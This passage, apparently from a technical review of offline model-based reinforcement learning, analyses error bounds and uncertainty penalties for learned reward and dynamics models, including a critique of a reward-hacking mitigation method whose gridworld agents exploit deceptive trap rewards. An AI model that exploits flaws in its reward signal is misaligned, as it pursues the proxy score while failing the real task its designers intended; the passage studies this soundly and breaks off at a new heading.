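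Three Lipschitz constants make this assumption precise. If two state-action pairs are a distance x apart, their next states are at most L_f times x apart, and their rewards differ by at most L_r times x. Likewise, the policy's actions in two states differ by at most L_π times the distance between the states. Lemma 1 of the paper then says that, for deterministic dynamics,

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ [1/(1 − γ)] ρ + [γL_r(1 + L_π) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)))] d,

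provided that γL_f(1 + L_π) is less than 1.

Each step multiplies the gap between the imagined and real trajectories by at most k = L_f(1 + L_π), then adds at most d. The factor 1 + L_π is there because a policy in a slightly different state also takes a slightly different action. If k is 0.5, the gap never exceeds 2d. If k is 1, the gap can grow by d at every step. If k is more than 1/γ, the gap can grow faster than discounting shrinks its effect, and the lemma gives no bound.

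At γ = 0.99, the coefficient on the reward error is 100 whatever k is. Taking L_r(1 + L_π) = 1, the coefficient on the dynamics error is 196 at k = 0.5, 908 at k = 0.9 and 9,900 at k = 1. So where the dynamics shrink small deviations, the dynamics coefficient is a fixed multiple of the effective horizon, much as the reward coefficient is, rather than growing with its square as in the simulation lemma. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that in another class of models, return error can grow with the square of the planning horizon for dynamics errors but only linearly for reward errors.

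Timor and colleagues tested the lemma on 525 small problems in which they knew all the constants: 150 synthetic problems and 375 linear-quadratic control problems, a textbook type with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. The bound held every time, as expected of a proved bound whose assumptions are met, but it was usually loose. The median ratio of the bound to the actual gap was about 65 overall, 29 on the control problems and 286 on the synthetic ones. In the tightest cases, however, the actual gap was 99.9% of the bound, and in at least a quarter of the synthetic problems it was more than half. Dividing the bound by 65 to make it realistic would therefore be unsafe.

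The condition on k is probably a bigger limitation than the looseness. A legged robot about to tip over violates the condition, because a tiny difference in posture determines whether it keeps walking or falls. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when the condition fails.

### Reward models on states that the dynamics model generates

The reward model has to be accurate on states that the dynamics model generates as well as on states visited in the real environment, because training in imagination applies it to the generated states. The identity derived above averages the reward error only over real visits, but V̂ also contains the reward model's errors on generated states.

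A second exact identity brings them into the open. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) in the derivation, instead of the term used before, gives

V̂(π) − V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Ê[reward error + γ × (dynamics error applied to V)],

where Ê averages over the visits that the policy makes in the learned model. For the risky plan, the reward error of 0.3 now counts on the 80% of imagined attempts that reach the goal, and contributes 0.24. The dynamics error applies to the true value of 0.5 and contributes 0.15. The total is still 0.39, but the cross term has moved from the dynamics model's share to the reward model's. Whether the reward model is responsible for 0.15 or 0.24 depends only on whose visits one counts.

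The worst-case bounds avoid this question by assuming that the reward error is at most ρ in every state. Timor and colleagues need this assumption because their proof compares the learned and true rewards at generated states. It is a strong assumption for offline data, because a reward model fitted to recorded or labelled trajectories has a guarantee only for its average error on similar data, but the bound requires it to be accurate even in states with no labels.

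Some generated states could not occur in reality, and it is unclear what an accurate reward for them would be. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates the problem in a small video game where a ship shoots at three targets. The player loses 1 point per shot and earns 10 for a hit or 20 for a bullseye, which are distinguished by the shape of the explosion. The dynamics model predicted each pixel from a neighbourhood too small to draw explosions correctly. A hand-written reward function identified hits by their explosions, so it gave no reward for hits on the imagined screens. Planning with this reward function failed, even though it was correct on every real screen.

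Talvitie solved this by running the same actions side by side in the game and in the dynamics model, and training the reward model to predict, from each generated screen, the reward the game gave at that moment. Planning then worked about as well as with a perfect model. The new reward function was wrong by the rules of the game, since it rewarded explosions that cannot exist, but its errors cancelled those of the dynamics model.

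Talvitie also proved that the error in value is at most the discounted sum of the differences between the real rewards and the rewards predicted in the parallel run. This bound has no separate term for dynamics error and is never looser than the corresponding sum of a reward term and a dynamics term. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and actions chosen without looking at the state. Offline, an agent can make these comparisons only for action sequences already in the records, so it lacks the real rewards needed to evaluate a new policy's actions.

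### Measurements on generated states

Current robotics systems use reward models in this way. *WMPO* (2025), a method for training robot policies inside generated video, fits a success classifier to real trajectories and then applies it to imagined ones. An imagined trajectory counts as a success if any short clip from it scores above a threshold, so the classifier has many chances to mistake a failure for a success. With 45 clips and a 1% chance of a false success on each, 36% of failed trajectories would pass if the clips were independent. Real clips overlap, so the figure would be lower, but taking the maximum score still biases the result towards false successes.

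The most direct measurement of how reward predictions deteriorate comes from simulated driving. In *Dreamer-SAC*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a world model that predicts both the next state and the reward. They started it from 512 recorded situations and gave it the same actions that the car had taken. The average absolute error in reward rose from 0.855 after one step to 3.698 after five. Part of the increase must come from drift in the states rather than from the reward predictor. Surprisingly, the model predicted large penalties, such as those for crashes, too often, so its mistakes on recorded actions were partly pessimistic. In a separate test, Li and colleagues trained policies on imagined trajectories of different lengths. Trajectories of 20 steps gave the highest value estimates but a lower return (285.6) than trajectories of five steps (371.4).

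Other studies come closer to separating the two errors. *GroundedDream* (2026) tested a success classifier on 500 real videos from a robot-arm simulator, where the dynamics are correct by definition. The classifier was right on 93.6% of them, but it was more likely to accept a failure (24 of 224) than to reject a success (8 of 276). These errors alone raised the estimated success rate from 55.2% to 58.4%. For generated videos, the paper instead reports how often the successful action sequence in a success-failure pair gets the higher score. This was 79% for a video model without the paper's trajectory-alignment training and 85% with it, where chance would be 50%. Because the two measures are different, subtracting one from the other wouldn't show how much less accurate the classifier is on generated frames.

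*DreamTrue* (2026) used people instead of a reward model to judge the generated videos. Across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, the baseline video models still overestimated success, mostly for weak policies. According to the fitted line, a policy with a true success rate of 10% appeared to succeed about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% appeared to succeed about 91% of the time. The typical mistake was to show a failed grasp as a completed task. Dynamics error alone can therefore produce false successes that even a flawless reward model would reward.

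The clearest evidence about the reward model's own errors on generated frames comes from *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which compared two judges. The study generated videos from recorded robot actions and checked whether each showed the true outcome. In one task, 90% of the videos did. A reward predictor built into the video model also matched the true outcome 90% of the time, but a general-purpose vision-language model judging the same frames matched it only 58% of the time. The vision-language model must therefore have contradicted what the frames showed in at least 32% of cases. In the other two settings compared, it matched the true outcome 84% of the time, against 88% and 94% for the built-in predictor.

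The built-in predictor shares its internal representation with the video generator, and training the two together made the videos more accurate. Over eight tasks, the predictor matched the true outcome 87% of the time, close to the 89% for the frames. But a predictor that closely follows the frames will also tend to reward a false success that they show. Such shared errors increase the overestimate, as the earlier calculation with correlated errors showed.

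One result points the other way. *Rollback* (2026) replayed the actions of eight failed real attempts in its video model, five times each, and its reward model classified none of the 40 generated videos as successes, even though pixel error grew 1.74-fold between the first and last quarters of the videos. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the video model had been trained on those same attempts and a reward model that always output "failure" would have scored just as well. If the eight attempts are the independent units, zero false successes is compatible with an actual false-success rate as high as 31%.

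Even short predictions can go wrong when the data contain no failures. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt a learned simulator for a four-legged robot from 10,000 recorded steps. None of them included a fall, so the part that predicts when an episode ends, and all reward with it, had no examples to learn from. Policies trained in the single-network versions of the simulator fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. Drift over a long imagined trajectory does not fully explain this gap, because the learned simulators predicted at most 12% of real falls within 0.2 seconds even when given the true history. The policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original authors' policy.

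None of these studies tests one reward model on matched real and generated videos while also having people judge what the generated videos show. That comparison would measure how much worse the reward model performs on generated states, separately from errors in the states themselves.

### What a pessimistic estimate has to subtract

For the purpose of pessimism, the errors add. In the second identity, the true value V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). So at each imagined step, an agent can subtract from the predicted reward both an upper bound on the reward error and γ/(1 − γ) times an upper bound on the total variation distance. The policy's value under these reduced rewards never exceeds its true value, so the agent needs no third penalty for the interaction between the two errors.

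The errors compound because the dynamics model determines which states the imagined trajectories visit, and how often, and therefore how much each reward error affects the estimate. The bound on reward error must therefore hold on generated states, and the agent must weight the error by how often imagined trajectories visit them. For the risky plan, subtracting 0.24 for the reward and 0.15 for the dynamics lowers the estimate from 0.64 to the true value of 0.25. If the agent instead weights the reward error by real visits, as an audit on recorded trajectories would, it subtracts only 0.15 for the reward. The estimate, though meant to be pessimistic, is then 0.34, which is too high by the cross term of 0.09.

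## Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

An agent can be pessimistic without a new planning algorithm if it lowers the predicted reward wherever a model may be wrong, then trains on the lowered rewards as usual. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), short for model-based offline policy optimization, presents the best-known form of this method, which addresses errors in the dynamics model. A learned reward model needs a second penalty, weighted differently from the first.

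### From an error bound to a penalty

As shown earlier, if the agent subtracts γ/(1 − γ) times an upper bound on the dynamics error from the reward at each imagined step, a policy's estimated value does not exceed its true value. If the agent knows the reward function, it needs no other penalty.

MOPO builds this into the reward. Let u(s, a) be a function that is never smaller than the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalized reward is

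r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a), with λ = γ/(1 − γ).

A policy's value in the learned model under r̃ can therefore serve as the pessimistic estimate L. The agent's loss relative to any policy g is then at most 2λ times the discounted total of u along the trajectories g produces in the learned model. The factor of 2 arises because g's value in the learned model may already be too low before the penalty lowers it further.

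At γ = 0.99, the weight λ is 99, so an uncertainty of just over 0.01 cancels the highest possible reward. Even if u is only 0.001 at every step of g, the bound allows a loss of 19.8 out of a maximum value of 100.

Nobody has a u that provably bounds the error of a neural network, so Yu and colleagues use a heuristic. They train several networks, each predicting a normal distribution over the next state and the reward together. The agent receives the average of the predicted rewards, minus λ times the largest standard deviation any network predicts. This u reflects the noise each network predicts, not how much their predictions differ. If five networks predicted rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, all with standard deviations near zero, the agent would receive 0.5 with almost no penalty.

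Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a public collection of recorded movements by simulated robots, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO scored higher than a similar algorithm without the penalty on 11 of 12 datasets, but on the twelfth it scored 23.7 against 56.0. In another test, the data came from a robot running, but the agent was rewarded for making it jump while running. MOPO earned a return of 4,017, against 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded trajectory, so the penalty did not confine the agent to copying its data.

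### Stopping where the models disagree

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues also published in 2020, uses a threshold instead of a graded penalty. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the practical rule. For each state and action, the agent measures the distance between the next states predicted by each pair of models in an ensemble. If the largest distance exceeds the threshold, the agent moves to HALT, a low-reward state that it cannot leave.

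MOPO and MOReL treat a single uncertain action differently. Suppose a policy earns 1 at every step, with γ = 0.99, and only its first action is uncertain, with u = 0.1. MOPO's theoretical penalty lowers the value from 100 to 90.1. Under MOReL, the agent loses everything after that action if the disagreement is above the threshold, and nothing if it is below. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the graded penalty because it lets the agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

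HALT deters the agent only if its reward is low enough. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined trajectories in unreliable regions and counts all later rewards as zero, which it shows is equivalent to a HALT state with zero reward. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, a zero-reward HALT would lead the agent to seek out unreliable regions to stop the penalties. A designer can easily make this mistake with a reward model fitted to preference labels, because the labels do not determine where zero lies. The designer has to set HALT's reward below the reward model's lowest scores, and check it again whenever the reward model changes.

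*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the original theory of MOPO and MOReL assumes a known reward function, and proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also learns the reward. Yu and colleagues suggest treating an unknown reward as another state variable, so that u must bound the error in the state and reward predictions together.

### Penalizing the reward model

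A designer can also fit several reward models to the same data and subtract a multiple of the spread in their predictions from the mean prediction. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two options, only one of which appears in the data. The spread was about ten times as large for the unrecorded option as for the recorded one. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chose the recorded option, even when the other was better.

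Taking the minimum over the reward models has a similar effect. The minimum tends to fall further below the mean as the number of models grows, so adding models is like raising the penalty weight. Taking the minimum at each step can also give a lower total than taking it over the whole trajectory. Suppose one model scores two steps at 0.2 and 0.8, and another scores them at 0.8 and 0.2. Both models give the trajectory a total of 1, but the step-by-step minimums add up to only 0.4.

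Reward models fitted to preference labels must first be measured relative to the same reference policy, because otherwise two models that differ only by a constant would appear to disagree everywhere.

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, statistics supplies a formula for the uncertainty. Let φ(s, a) be the vector of features and let the true reward be θ·φ(s, a) for some unknown weights θ. After n observed rewards, define the matrix

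Λ = I + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + φₙφₙᵀ.

The uncertainty is then β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where β depends on the noise, the number of features and the required confidence. This is called an elliptical width because the weights θ that fit the data well form an ellipsoid, which is narrow in directions with many observations. Suppose the data contain the feature vector (1, 0) a hundred times and (0, 1) once. The width is about 0.10β for (1, 0) and 0.71β for (0, 1). It is also 0.71β for (1, 1), because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the second feature.

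For preference labels, each φ in Λ becomes the difference between the total features of the two trajectories in a pair. If a feature has the same total in both trajectories of every pair, the labels carry no information about its weight, however many labels there are. The width reflects this missing information, whereas an ensemble of neural networks might happen to agree on the weight anyway.

### One objective with two weights

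With a learned reward model and a learned dynamics model, the agent trains on

r̂(s, a) − λ_R u_R(s, a) − λ_T u_T(s, a),

where u_R is the reward uncertainty and u_T the dynamics uncertainty. These have different units. The reward uncertainty is already an amount of reward, so if u_R bounds the reward error, λ_R should be 1. If u_T is a total variation distance, it is a probability, and λ_T has to convert it into lost return. When nothing is known about the value of the next state, the conversion uses the largest possible reward and the horizon, which gives λ_T = γ/(1 − γ) for rewards between 0 and 1.

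In the two-plan example, suppose both uncertainties about the risky plan are 0.3, the actual size of the errors. The reward penalty is 0.24, as before, and the dynamics penalty is 0.3 times the largest possible reward, 1, or 0.30. Together they lower the estimate from 0.64 to 0.10. This is a valid lower bound, but it is 0.15 below the true value of 0.25 because the agent has to allow for a goal worth 1 when the goal is really worth 0.5. If both uncertainties about the safe plan are 0.05, its estimate falls only from 0.45 to about 0.36, so the agent correctly chooses the safe plan.

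A single λ cannot weight both uncertainties correctly. At γ = 0.99, the correct weights are 1 for the reward and 99 for the dynamics. Setting both to 1 subtracts only 0.01 for a dynamics error that could lower the return by 0.99, while setting both to 99 subtracts 0.99 for a reward error of 0.01. A compromise tuned for one task also fails when the horizon or reward scale changes. A longer horizon raises λ_T but not λ_R. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises u_R tenfold but leaves u_T unchanged, so λ_T must rise tenfold while λ_R stays at 1.

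If u_T is a distance between predicted states, its size depends on the units, so switching from metres to millimetres makes it a thousand times larger. The right λ_T is then γ times the maximum change in value per unit of distance. Yu and colleagues also derive this version, but warn that its assumption is generally impossible to verify.

In MOPO's own implementation, a shared weight can hide reward uncertainty because u is a norm over all the predicted quantities, and the reward is only one of them. With 17 state variables and one reward, each with a predicted standard deviation of 0.1, doubling the reward's standard deviation raises u by only 8%. Later systems have kept the single weight. *MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which transfers policies between environments with different dynamics, subtracts a multiple of the next-state uncertainty from a learned reward, but nothing for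 uncertainty in the reward model. It does train the reward model on both real and predicted next states, which should reduce the model's errors on generated states.

### Choosing the weights without real trials

The theoretical weights assume that u_R and u_T are true upper bounds on the errors. With heuristic estimates, the weights also have to correct for how far off each estimate is. Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ and suggest a larger value when u underestimates the error and a smaller one when u overestimates it.

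In benchmark studies, researchers usually choose the penalty by testing the resulting policies in the true environment. Ni and colleagues acknowledge doing this, and the methods they compare against are tuned the same way. An agent limited to hospital records cannot do this. The choice can greatly affect performance. Adding a penalty to Ni and colleagues' method raised its score on one dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, but heavy penalties significantly lowered its scores on six of eight low-quality datasets.

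The agent cannot choose the weights by maximizing the penalized value, because weights of zero always maximize it. Instead, the designer can use held-out data, raising λ_R until λ_R u_R exceeds the reward error on, say, 95% of the records, and setting λ_T separately in the same way from errors in predicted value. But held-out records resemble the training data, so this calibration may fail on the unfamiliar states where the penalties matter most. Calibration is harder with preference labels, because a label shows only which of two trajectories is better.

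*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) proposes TOReL, a method that tunes such settings from recorded data alone. It treats an ensemble of models as a sample of plausible environments. It tunes the models using an estimate of how far their predictions are from the true dynamics, and tunes the policy's training using the performance that the models predict. In the paper's experiments, TOReL matched or beat another approach that evaluates policies from recorded data, and was competitive with tuning by real trials.

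TOReL evaluates policies with learned models, so errors shared by the whole ensemble can still make its evaluations wrong. The optimizer's curse is milder here than in planning because the designer compares perhaps ten settings rather than thousands of plans. Tuning separate weights for reward and dynamics would also require the set of plausible environments to include plausible reward models fitted to the labels.

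### Dividing instead of subtracting

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes dividing by uncertainty. The method, UARD, scores an action as

J = μ / [1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)],

where μ is the average of several value estimates, σ_m is their spread, and σ_h is the spread of rewards from several simulated human annotators. The experiments set λ to 2, and α and β to 0.5. Singha argues that subtraction can wipe out the learning signal where uncertainty is high, whereas division shrinks a positive score smoothly and never makes it negative.

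Division raises negative values, when a penalty for uncertainty should lower them. An action with an estimated value of −6 and both spreads equal to 1 gets a score of −6/3 = −2, so the agent prefers it to an action it knows is worth −3. Singha's proof that scores stay non-negative assumes that μ is non-negative, but values can be negative in any task with negative rewards.

Division also makes the ranking depend on where zero is set. Suppose one action has a value of 4 and a divisor of 1.25, and another is certainly worth 3. The uncertain action ranks higher, 3.2 to 3. If every value rises by 10, the certain action ranks higher, 13 to 11.2. Preference labels don't fix the zero point, so they can't determine which action UARD should choose. Subtraction avoids this problem because adding a constant to every value doesn't change the differences between actions.

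Singha also proves that learning with discounted rewards converges. The proof assumes a fixed discount, but in practice σ_m changes as the value estimates are updated. The proof also applies the discount to the immediate reward, while the scoring rule applies it to the whole estimated value. Convergence does not make J a lower bound on the true value, so UARD lacks the guarantee that motivates subtraction.

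UARD's main reported result is a 93.6% reduction in reward hacking. In a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 10 at the goal and a deceptive reward of 4 at each of three "trap" squares, UARD visited traps 274 times over the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 times for a standard agent. But its average reward was only 1.23. Walking directly to the goal would earn about 8 after step penalties, so UARD seems to have avoided most traps without reliably completing the task. In the six-by-six grid, its average true return of −4.0 equals the total penalty for using all 40 steps without reaching the goal.

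Some of the figures also conflict. Singha reports an average gap of 3.2 between UARD's observed and true returns in the six-by-six grid, but the reported averages, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. The paper also gives two different counts of UARD's trap visits in the last 100 episodes in the ten-by-ten grid, 10 and 274.

The design of the simulated annotators favours the method. One annotator's noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 on traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so σ_h effectively marks the traps for the agent. The most informative result is that a version without σ_h reduced trap visits in the final evaluation from 16.2 to 4. This suggests that acting on disagreement between value estimates can help. But UARD has no learned dynamics model, and its agents learn by interacting with the environment, so the experiments provide little evidence about offline planning with two learned models.

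### Uncertainty that does not affect value

Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, raise a more basic objection to the dynamics penalty. They argue that uncertainty about the next state is a different quantity from reward and may not reduce the reward at all. If a robot's foot might land slightly to the left or the right, and the robot can walk on equally well from either position, the agent has no reason to avoid the step, but a penalty based on disagreement about the next state would still discourage it.

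Their alternative measures uncertainty by its effect on value. The agent keeps a probability distribution, or belief, over possible transition rules. For each action, it draws N rules from this belief, ranks them by the expected value of what follows, and continues with the k-th lowest. Suppose two outcomes are equally plausible, N is 2 and k is 1. If both outcomes are worth 50, the agent expects 50, however different the two states look. If one is worth 50 and the other 10, the agent expects 50 only when both draws give the better outcome, which happens a quarter of the time, and expects 10 otherwise. Its overall estimate is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20, compared with a plain average of 30.

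Guo and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivalent to planning with a belief reweighted toward dynamics with low values. Raising N makes the agent more pessimistic, and raising k makes it less so. Setting both to 1 gives ordinary averaging. On D4RL, the method clearly beat the previous best in 9 of 18 cases and was competitive in the rest, without separate tuning for each task.

The method assumes a known reward but should extend naturally to an uncertain one. Each candidate would pair a reward model with a transition rule, and the agent would rank the pairs by reward plus discounted future value. Both uncertainties would then be in units of return, so λ_R and λ_T would be unnecessary. However, the ranking would depend on value estimates, which can be wrong even when the dynamics model is perfect.

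### Failure with a perfect dynamics model

If penalties work by guarding against dynamics errors, they should become unnecessary as the model improves. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. All penalties based on dynamics uncertainty then fall to zero, so methods that differ only in their penalty become identical. On nine D4RL datasets, this change lowered the score of a leading method, MOBILE, by more than 80% in five cases:

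| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The cause is that imagined trajectories are short. To keep model errors from accumulating, these methods start each trajectory at a recorded state and stop after a few steps. The agent then updates its value estimate for each action towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Some states, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states, are reachable only on the last step. The agent uses their estimated values as targets but never tries an action from them, so it never corrects those estimates. Training steers the policy towards the edge-of-reach states whose values the agent overestimates,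 and the error spreads backwards to other states.

Two observations support this account. In the D4RL experiments, estimated values exploded even though the imagined rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones. Rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain such values. In a simple test environment, Sims and colleagues supplied correct values only for edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled in training, and this fixed the problem completely.

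Penalties on dynamics uncertainty may therefore succeed partly by accident. This uncertainty tends to be high far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so penalizing it also steers the agent away from those states. Sims and colleagues' method, RAVL, has no dynamics penalty. It instead trains several value functions and takes the lowest estimate for the next state, and it works with both the learned and the true dynamics.

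This does not contradict MOPO's theorem, which assumes that the agent optimizes its value over full-length trajectories in the learned model. But it does make a good benchmark score weak evidence that u measures dynamics error. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's dynamics models are highly accurate, and that tasks with worse models may need protection against both dynamics errors and value errors. A combined penalty on reward and dynamics uncertainty would also need protection against value errors, because these would remain at edge-of-reach states even if the reward and dynamics models were perfect.

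### Longer imagined trajectories

Ni and colleagues address the same problem with much longer imagined trajectories. After H steps, the weight on the final value estimate is γ^H. At γ = 0.99, this is 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256, so an error in the value estimate at the end of a long trajectory has little influence. Their method, NEUBAY, ends a trajectory only when ensemble disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data, and its trajectories routinely last 64 to 512 steps. When they lowered the cut-off to the 90th percentile of recorded disagreement, the average score on 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the typical failure was severe overestimation of value.

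Dynamics errors accumulate again over long trajectories. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) reduces this problem by predicting the result of several actions at once. With chunks of 10 actions, a 100-step trajectory requires 10 successive predictions instead of 100.

NEUBAY also allows a cleaner test of penalties, because long trajectories already limit the value errors. Ni and colleagues added a penalty proportional to disagreement, scaled so that λ is the amount subtracted at the average disagreement in the recorded data:

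| Average score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| AntMaze navigation (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average, penalties added nothing useful once the agent had another way to control value errors, which fits Sims and colleagues' explanation. The AntMaze results show that even a small penalty can hurt badly when rewards are rare, since the agent has to cross many uncertain states before it earns anything. But penalties brought large gains on some individual datasets, such as the rise from 54.2 to 105.8, and NEUBAY still uses disagreement to decide where to stop.

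NEUBAY trains for good average performance across plausible environments and is designed for the agent to explore after deployment, so it isn't a pessimistic method either. In the two-option example, its agent briefly tries the unrecorded option and keeps it if it is better. This is sensible when a bad trial does little harm, but it gives up the protection that a hospital would want from pessimism.

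## What ensemble disagreement detects and misses

Many uncertainty penalties rely on an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task. The designer can't measure a model's error on states missing from the data, so the penalty uses the spread of the ensemble's predictions as a proxy. This works only if the models disagree where they are wrong.

Each network starts from different random parameters and trains on the data in a different order or on a different random sample of it. Training fits all of them to the same recorded outcomes, so they make similar predictions near the data. Far from the data, training doesn't correct their predictions, which depend on their starting parameters and on how that kind of network extrapolates. The models can disagree there because their starting parameters differ, but they may also extrapolate in the same way, and then they can make similar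 errors.

### Ignorance and randomness

Ensemble disagreement is meant to measure ignorance, which more data would reduce, and not randomness in the environment. Five models fitted to thousands of tosses of a fair coin will all estimate the chance of heads at about 0.5, so they agree even though the next toss is unpredictable. If the data are only one head and one tail, models fitted to random resamples will each estimate the chance at 0, 0.5 or 1, so they can disagree widely.

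*Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) further divides ignorance into estimation error, which comes from too little data, and approximation error, which arises when no model in the chosen family matches the truth. Disagreement mostly reflects estimation error. If a type of network can't represent the jolt of a foot hitting the ground, every member of the ensemble may smooth it over in much the same way.

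In a deterministic environment, any noise that a network predicts must reflect the network's own errors. The robot simulators in D4RL are deterministic, which may be why MOPO's penalty works there even though it uses predicted noise and ignores disagreement.

### Four measures

Suppose three dynamics models predict that a robot's next position will be 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 metres, with predicted standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The usual measures give:

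| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pairwise distance (MOReL) | Gap between the two mean predictions that are furthest apart | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation of the means | Typical distance of the mean predictions from their average | 0.12 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | Highest noise level that any one model predicts | 0.20 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | Square root of the variance of the means plus the average predicted variance | 0.19 |

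Only the first two are pure measures of disagreement. The measures that take a maximum also tend to grow as the designer adds models, so a penalty weight tuned for five models may be too large for ten. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) found that the ensemble standard deviation and its square changed least with the number of models.

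### How well the measures track dynamics error

Lu and colleagues also tested whether these measures are high where the dynamics model is wrong. In one test, they trained ensembles on one D4RL dataset and evaluated them on others from the same simulated robot. The other test was closer to what happens in planning. They trained policies in the learned model without any penalty, picked those whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed each imagined step in the real simulator to get the true next state. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the squared prediction error, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering:

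| Measure | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest pairwise distance | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

These are respectable correlations, though on HalfCheetah they fell by about 0.2 when the states came from policies that exploited the model. I suspect they would be lower still for an agent that trains with the penalty. Nothing discouraged Lu and colleagues' policies from visiting states where the ensemble disagreed, whereas the penalty steers an agent toward errors that the ensemble doesn't flag.

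A penalty most needs to catch large errors. When a step from the 1% with the largest errors was randomly paired with an ordinary step, it had the higher ensemble standard deviation 93% of the time. But such steps are rare, so many of the flagged steps were false alarms. Averaged over possible thresholds, only about a quarter of the flagged steps were among the worst 1%.

The measures were worse at detecting distance from the data than at detecting dynamics errors. For the most extreme 10% of steps, the corresponding figure was 90% for dynamics errors and 79% for distance from the nearest recorded state and action. Lu and colleagues suggest this could be an advantage, because the agent can use unfamiliar states that the model happens to predict well. I think it is also a risk when the reward model is learned. If the members of the dynamics ensemble correctly agree far from the data, the agent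 receives no penalty there and may reach states where the reward model has no labels.

A high rank correlation also doesn't determine how large the penalty should be, since halving every value of u would leave the correlation unchanged. When Lu and colleagues tuned the penalty weight separately for 12 datasets, the best weights ranged from 0.21 to 39.

Disagreement can also lead ensembles to overstate their errors. Benechehab and colleagues found this for one-step predictions on Hopper, where each member's predicted noise already accounted for its error and the spread between members was added on top. A single network that predicted each state variable conditional on the previous ones was better calibrated one step ahead on all four datasets. Agents penalized by this network's predicted noise scored 67 on the medium dataset, compared with 14 for agents using the ensemble, and scored about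 twice as high as the ensemble agents on two others. The comparison used one robot and three random seeds. Ten steps ahead, the results were mixed, and on random data the single network explained 50% of the variance, compared with 94% for the ensemble.

### Stopping predictions when the models disagree

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) uses disagreement to train the dynamics model itself. The model, which simulates a four-legged robot, has one shared network with five output heads. During training, it predicts further and further ahead from its own predictions and stops once the variance between the heads passes a threshold. This method matched the accuracy of training with a fixed 32-step horizon while using 72% fewer prediction steps.

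One of the paper's own checks weakens this evidence that disagreement detects errors. The check replayed the prediction lengths from one run in a new run that ignored disagreement, and accuracy was the same to within the variation between seeds. The benefit came from starting with short predictions and lengthening them, and disagreement was a convenient way to find that schedule.

Zymla and colleagues then trained policies in the finished model with a MOPO-style penalty. Without the penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward but visited states where the heads disagreed more. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated return and lowered the imagined task reward. A narrower gap means the agent's expectations are more accurate, but it does not necessarily mean the robot walks better, because the gap can close entirely through a fall in imagined return.

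### Reward ensembles and over-optimization

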